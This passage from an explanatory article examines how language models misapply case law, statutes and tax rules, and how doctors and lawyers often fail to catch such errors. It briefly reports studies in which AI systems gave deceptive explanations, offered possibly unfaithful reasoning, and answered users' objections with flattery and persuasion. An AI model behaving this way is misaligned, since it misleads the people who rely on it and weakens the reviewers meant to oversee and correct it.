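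Demir's experiment reproduces one way a real case can be matched with the wrong rule. It uses CaseHOLD, a test built from US judgments. When judges cite a case, they often add a short note in brackets giving its holding, the point of law it decided. Each question shows the citing passage with that note removed and offers five possible holdings.

In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case and added the option that none of the holdings applied. Six language models picked a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of these questions. In one question, a judge had declined to invent a remedy that only looked fairer in hindsight. All six models chose a holding from a different case, which was about raising claims and pursuing remedies late and used some of the same vocabulary.

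Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most careful of the six, at 38 percent, and it had answered 88 percent of the ordinary questions correctly. That high score did little to predict how often it would choose a wrong answer when the right one was missing. Models showed the same weakness on the medical exams from which researchers had removed the correct option.

It isn't clear whether this is a knowledge error. A model that remembered the cited case could have rejected all five holdings. But when Demir hid the names and references of the cases, the results indicated that models know much of the case law but don't depend on it for their answers. They seem to work mostly from the surrounding passage and to choose the closest match when the passage doesn't settle the answer. The models also ran at their lowest reasoning setting (GPT-4o-mini has none), so more reasoning might have made them more careful.

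Demir also tested decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. One of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of the questions with no right answer. The same caution led it to reject all the holdings in 26 percent of the questions that did have a right answer, compared with under 8 percent for each of the language models. That may be a good tradeoff for a lawyer, since an unnecessary rejection means more research, while a wrong holding can reach a judge. The best language model's wrong citations fell by half when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed.

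A model can make false statements about a judgment even when it has the text. In *ChatGPT Unveils Its Limits* (2025), researchers used ChatGPT to extract principles of law from judgments. It sometimes misclassified a fact or one party's argument as a principle, and these mistakes were easy to spot. In other cases it invented principles, including three for a single judgment, all on subjects unrelated to the text.

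When a model misclassifies a party's argument, it has misunderstood a text it has. The invented principles are harder to explain. ChatGPT sometimes cited a file from earlier in the session instead of the one under analysis, so it may have been working from the wrong judgment. If so, the facts it needed were effectively unavailable to it, even though the researchers had supplied the document.

### Laws that no model can have memorised

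Researchers can remove most of the doubt about what a model remembers by testing it on invented laws instead of real cases and statutes. In *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023), Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme first tested GPT-3 on questions based on real US tax statutes. They found that it remembered those statutes imperfectly, so a wrong answer could have come from bad memory or bad reasoning. They then wrote simple statutes that could not have been in its training text, and GPT-3 did poorly on straightforward questions about them.

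A statute of this kind might read:

- Section 1: A brask is any dulver that weighs more than 10 marps.
- Section 2: Every brask owes a toll, unless it wears a green collar.
- Section 3: The exception for green collars does not apply on feast days.

A dulver that weighs 14 marps and wears a green collar owes the toll if it crosses the bridge on a feast day. It is heavy enough to be a brask, and the feast day cancels the exemption its collar would normally give it. A model that gets this wrong has probably stopped at the exemption in section 2 without applying the feast-day rule.

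The prompt contains the whole law, so a missing legal fact can't explain that answer. Changing one detail at a time can show where the reasoning fails. If the model answers correctly for a dulver with no collar, it can apply the definition and the basic rule. If it also answers correctly for an ordinary day, the error is in how it applies the exception to the exception. Yu and colleagues used the same principle when they invented families and places to test whether models could combine facts.

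Nonsense words may make a problem harder than the same problem about landlords and tenants, so failures on invented laws can overstate how badly a model reasons about familiar ones. The tests can also understate it, because three short sections contain none of the cross-references of a tax code, and their terms have not been through decades of litigation. A model could answer every question about the invented laws correctly and still misapply a real statute whose words have acquired a special meaning.

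Newer models handle supplied rules much better than GPT-3 did, but *Confidently Wrong* found the same kind of problem that section 3 would expose, and the contract errors in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* suggest a similar one. Frontier models can usually apply a single rule but are less dependable when one rule changes the effect of another.

### Calculating a tax return

Tax law is full of rules that change the effect of other rules, and it is useful to researchers because the answer is a number. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) uses test returns from Column Tax, a tax software company. Human experts wrote the returns, and an ordinary computer program confirmed the results. A model receives all the information about a taxpayer but has to supply the tax rules itself to calculate the 2024 US federal return.

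The test covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, all since superseded. Each model calculated fewer than a third of the returns correctly. A return counted as correct only if every line the test checked matched exactly, a harsh standard but close to the tax authority's. The models repeatedly misused the tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility.

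These failures can look alike on a return and have quite different causes. The following examples use the rules for 2024:

| Mistake | Effect | What may have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the percentage rates to a single person's taxable income of $40,010 instead of using the tax table | Tax of $4,569 instead of $4,571 | Didn't know that the table is compulsory at this income, or didn't apply that rule |
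| Uses the 2023 standard deduction for a single person | Taxable income $750 too high | Lacked the new figure or recalled the old one |
| Claims the full child tax credit for a 17-year-old | Credit up to $1,500 too high | Didn't know the age limit, or worked out the age wrongly |
| Adds up two wage statements incorrectly | Any amount | Arithmetic |

The first mistake comes from skipping the tax table, not from bad arithmetic. The table groups incomes into bands of $50 and taxes everyone in a band as if they earned the amount in the middle, so calculating tax on the exact income gives the wrong answer. *TaxCalcBench* also has a lenient score that accepts any line within $5 of the correct amount. Many errors from skipping the table would pass under that score, but a wrongly claimed child credit would not, and that kind of error can leave a taxpayer with a bill.

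The wrong credit is also the hardest error to trace to a cause. To qualify, the child must be under 17 at the end of the year. A model may have learned the limit as 18, or it may have the right limit but use the child's age on the wrong date. A paired probe about the age limit alone would help distinguish these two causes.

Repeated attempts can help show whether a model lacks a tax rule or fails for another reason. *TaxCalcBench* ran each model four times at each of five reasoning levels, and it distinguishes returns that a model gets right at least once from those it gets right every time. A model with a 60 percent chance of calculating a certain return correctly would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts, but only a 13 percent chance of succeeding in all four. A model is unlikely to get a whole return right to the dollar by luck, so if it succeeds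 once, it almost certainly has the rules that return requires, and any failed attempts had some other cause. If it never succeeds, it may lack a rule or make the same mistake every time.

The tax program that confirmed the results gets all of these returns right. It doesn't reason about the law, because people have already turned the rules into code. For returns like these, a model that collects the taxpayer's information and passes it to such a program could avoid the table errors and the arithmetic. The model could still go wrong if it recorded the child's date of birth incorrectly or never asked for it.

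## Whether human reviewers catch flawed reasoning

Most medical and legal questions have no equivalent of a tax program, so the usual safeguard is a person who checks the model's answer. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, according to the BMJ (2026). The journal calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can reliably correct complex AI systems' errors while also caring for patients. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, describes the clinician as the final filter, who often has little insight into how the AI reached its conclusion.

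Reviewers may be better at catching some kinds of error than others. If they catch most false facts but miss most bad inferences, the errors that reach patients and courts will mainly be reasoning failures, even when the model makes both kinds equally often.

### Looking up a fact and redoing an inference

Bad inferences are arguably harder to catch than false facts, because a reviewer can compare a fact with a source but has to redo an inference to check it. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, divides verification into three steps. The doctor first checks that the cited sources exist and contain the claims attributed to them. The second step is to check that the model interpreted the sources correctly, including their limitations and the patients they excluded. Finally, the doctor checks that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the individual patient.

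Ashoo considers the first step straightforward, the second slow, and the third more than most doctors have time for. Suppose a model recommends a blood thinner and cites a real trial in which the drug prevented strokes. A doctor who looks up the trial will find that result. But if the trial excluded people with recent bleeding and this patient bled last month, the doctor will notice the error only by reading the exclusion criteria and checking them against the patient's history. By then the doctor has done much of the work the model was supposed to save. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that double-checking can use up the time an AI tool saves.

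Omissions are even harder to catch, because the answer contains no statement to look up. A reviewer who confirms every sentence of a treatment plan can still miss the test it leaves out. Omissions made up most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark.

The argument has exceptions, though. Some inferences, such as a sum or a count of days, take seconds to check, while some facts take a long time, such as a page number that appears only in a subscription database. Difficulty does seem to matter, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to corroborate. But people often skip even the easy checks.

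### The cognitive surrender experiments

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

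In three experiments, 1,372 participants made a total of 9,593 attempts at puzzles. On most attempts, they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they responded as follows:

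| Condition | Accepted the wrong answer | Rejected it and answered correctly | Rejected it and still answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three experiments | 73.2% | 19.7% | 7.1% |
| 30-second limit per puzzle | 80.0% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Payment for correct answers, with feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | About 5% |

The 73.2 percent figure overstates the chatbot's harm, because many participants would have given the same wrong answer without it. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those who could consult it solved 71.0 percent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong ones. The faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 points on average. Participants consulted it on only about half of those trials, so if it had no effect on the others, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they consulted it.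 By that estimate, participants would have answered correctly on their own in roughly a third of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer.

Participants with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 percent on average compared with 65 percent for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence didn't fall significantly when they happened to get more wrong answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted even when the advice was wrong and people were rewarded for accuracy.

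Payment and feedback helped, but less than the table suggests. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned at once whether they had been right. They rejected faulty advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. But they also did much better on the puzzle they solved without the chatbot:

| Third experiment | Without the chatbot | When the chatbot was set to be wrong | Difference in points |
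|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 30.7% | 11.7 |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 45.5% | 18.7 |

The incentives made people think harder in general, and some of them then noticed that the chatbot was wrong. But faulty advice still reduced accuracy at least as much in the paid group as in the unpaid group.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test or said they enjoyed difficult thinking were less likely to. None of these traits is enough to make someone a safe reviewer, since even motivated participants accepted most of the wrong answers.

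Every planted error was a bad inference, and the puzzles needed no specialist knowledge. The results show that people can miss reasoning errors that would take seconds to expose. They can't show whether people catch false facts more often, because the chatbot never reasoned correctly from a false fact. The participants also had little at stake, no professional training and no responsibility for a patient. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, Shaw describes the experiments as a clean demonstration of the effect and not a complete map of how people use AI.

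### Doctors given wrong advice

Training and responsibility don't fully protect doctors either. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary medical resources. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

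Three reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians offered sound advice averaged 84.9 percent, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, and the second group's in 76.1 percent. These averages appear to cover all six cases, so the gap was probably about twice as large in the three cases where the second group's advice was flawed. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* adds that only about 70 percent of participants consulted the model, so some physicians in the second group may never have seen the wrong advice.

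The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes the errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of them. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day, and her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The model suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which is usually fatal, and cited a test of her muscles' electrical activity that wasn't in the case.

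This error combines a false fact with a wrong conclusion. A physician could catch it by searching the case for the muscle test, or by noticing that the symptoms and antibodies point to myasthenia gravis. The trial can't show which of these checks the physicians failed to make.

Studies of medical images come closer to testing bad inferences alone, because the reader has the evidence and only the interpretation is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and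 from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The radiologists couldn't look up the right rating, so they could find an error only by reading the image independently. Very experienced radiologists still went wrong more than half the time, but they did better than inexperienced ones, presumably because they could read the images more reliably on their own.

Doctors miss false information too. Ashoo reports a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8 percent of the hallucinations in medical text from GPT-4o. Thirteen percent found none, and detection was no better when the stakes were higher. If that rate is typical, we can't assume that people will look up a false statement just because they can.

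No published experiment appears to directly compare how often reviewers catch the two kinds of error. Participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments rejected about 27 percent of the wrong answers they received, and the junior clinicians detected 15.8 percent of hallucinations, but the people, tasks and definitions of success differed, so these figures don't show which kind of error is easier to catch. Ashoo also says there is little direct evidence on whether physicians notice a wrong conclusion when every citation is accurate.

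A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could show reviewers two versions of the model's answer about the patient on metformin whose eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is 25. One version would falsely state that doctors may prescribe the drug down to an eGFR of 20, then correctly infer from this that the prescription is acceptable. The other would give the true limit of 30 but still call the prescription acceptable. Both would make the same recommendation and pose the same danger, so any difference in how often reviewers caught the error would come from whether it was in the stated fact or the reasoning. Researchers would need many such pairs and would have to vary how obvious the errors were. In this example, the bad inference might be easier to spot because reviewers can see both the true limit and the patient's eGFR.

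### When the doctor's errors add to the model's

Human review works best if the reviewer and the model make different mistakes. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports on a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper arguing that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's accumulate rather than cancel out.

Suppose a doctor and a chatbot each get 10 percent of cases wrong. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in 1 percent of cases. In another 18 percent, only one will be wrong, and the disagreement may prompt the doctor to look again. Now suppose half of the doctor's errors lead the chatbot into the same mistake, perhaps because a doctor who suspects indigestion describes the stomach pain and leaves out the arm pain. Both will then be wrong in more than 5 percent of cases, and the doctor will take the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion.

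Models sometimes adopt a user's mistake, as they did when Chen and colleagues gave them nonsensical drug requests. In Thapa and colleagues' test, a wrong guess misled a small medical model far more than o4-mini, so the risk may depend heavily on the model. More medical knowledge wouldn't necessarily reduce that risk, because a chatbot can reason correctly from a doctor's incomplete description and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

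Reviewers can also introduce errors by rejecting good advice. Medical Economics describes a 2026 essay arguing that doctors who correct AI may make the results worse, partly because highly trained experts tend to override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate. It cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Advising reviewers to distrust the model more would therefore help them catch more of its mistakes but also lead them to reject more of its correct answers. To avoid this trade-off, they need some sign of which answers are wrong.

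### Explanations, warnings and training

There is only weak evidence that an AI's explanation helps reviewers catch flawed reasoning, even though it lets them follow that reasoning. Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and others in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the AI had used did little to restore it.

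Written explanations can make an error more persuasive. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024), participants judged news headlines or trivia statements after an AI called each one true or false, with or without a reason. Deceptive explanations convinced people more than honest ones did. The errors there concerned plain facts, so a persuasive explanation can lead people to accept a false fact as well as a bad inference. A model's explanation may also be unfaithful, in which case the reviewer is checking an argument that didn't produce the answer.

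Explanations may affect experts and the public differently. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* cites an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that found such a difference for explanations of AI skin diagnoses.

Questioning the model isn't an independent check either. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants from Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in an AI's output. The more they objected, the more the AI responded with flattery and other kinds of persuasion.

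There is better evidence for warnings that come from outside the model. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of Qazi and colleagues' trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, with each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. Each rating was an average across three language models from different families. The physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

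This method doesn't require the reviewer to know whether the error is a false fact or a bad inference. But the lights only work if the rating models reject the error. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so these models were not especially likely to share them. All three models may accept a mistake that models make naturally, such as choosing a familiar diagnosis over a rarer one, and give it a green light.

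Qazi and colleagues' trial can't measure the effect of the 20-hour training course, because every physician took it. The trial therefore doesn't support Ashoo's view that the course made no difference. As Bihorac points out, it shows only that trained physicians remained vulnerable.

### What the rules ask of the reviewer

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that makes recommendations to health professionals from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. One is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, rather than rely primarily on the software. The FDA decides how to apply these conditions.

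The condition helps doctors catch false facts, because they can check the guideline and the patient's test result if the software displays both. They can also spot a bad inference if the basis is short, as when an eGFR of 25 appears next to a limit of 30. The condition works less well when a model combines six studies and a long medical history, because the doctor would have to redo the synthesis. If the model omits a test, there is no stated basis for the omission to review. The condition also depends on the displayed basis being the real one, which is doubtful for a language model's written reasoning.

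Lawyers' duty to check the cases they cite covers real cases that don't support the claim, as well as invented ones. By signing a court filing, a lawyer certifies under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. The duty also applies under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from 2024, which says that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the AI tool and the task.

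Courts can most easily enforce checks for false facts. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify that a person would check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. That check catches invented cases but can easily miss misrepresented ones, and it doesn't catch a wrong conclusion drawn from correctly cited cases. Sanctions give lawyers a reason to be careful, as payment did for Shaw and Nave's participants. But those participants also learned immediately when they were wrong, while a lawyer may learn of a bad inference months later or never.

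The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. It doesn't single out errors of reasoning or errors of knowledge. Organisations that use the systems must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk systems include those that triage emergency patients and those that help judges research and interpret the law, but generally not lawyers' own research tools. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers.

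On paper, this rule is the best suited to reasoning failures, because it requires a person who can judge the conclusion and reject it. It also depends the most on reviewers' ability to catch flawed reasoning, which the experiments call into question. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study had training, the authority to ignore the model and access to other resources, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. That comes closer to redoing the inference, but the Act doesn't require it for a diagnosis or a legal argument.
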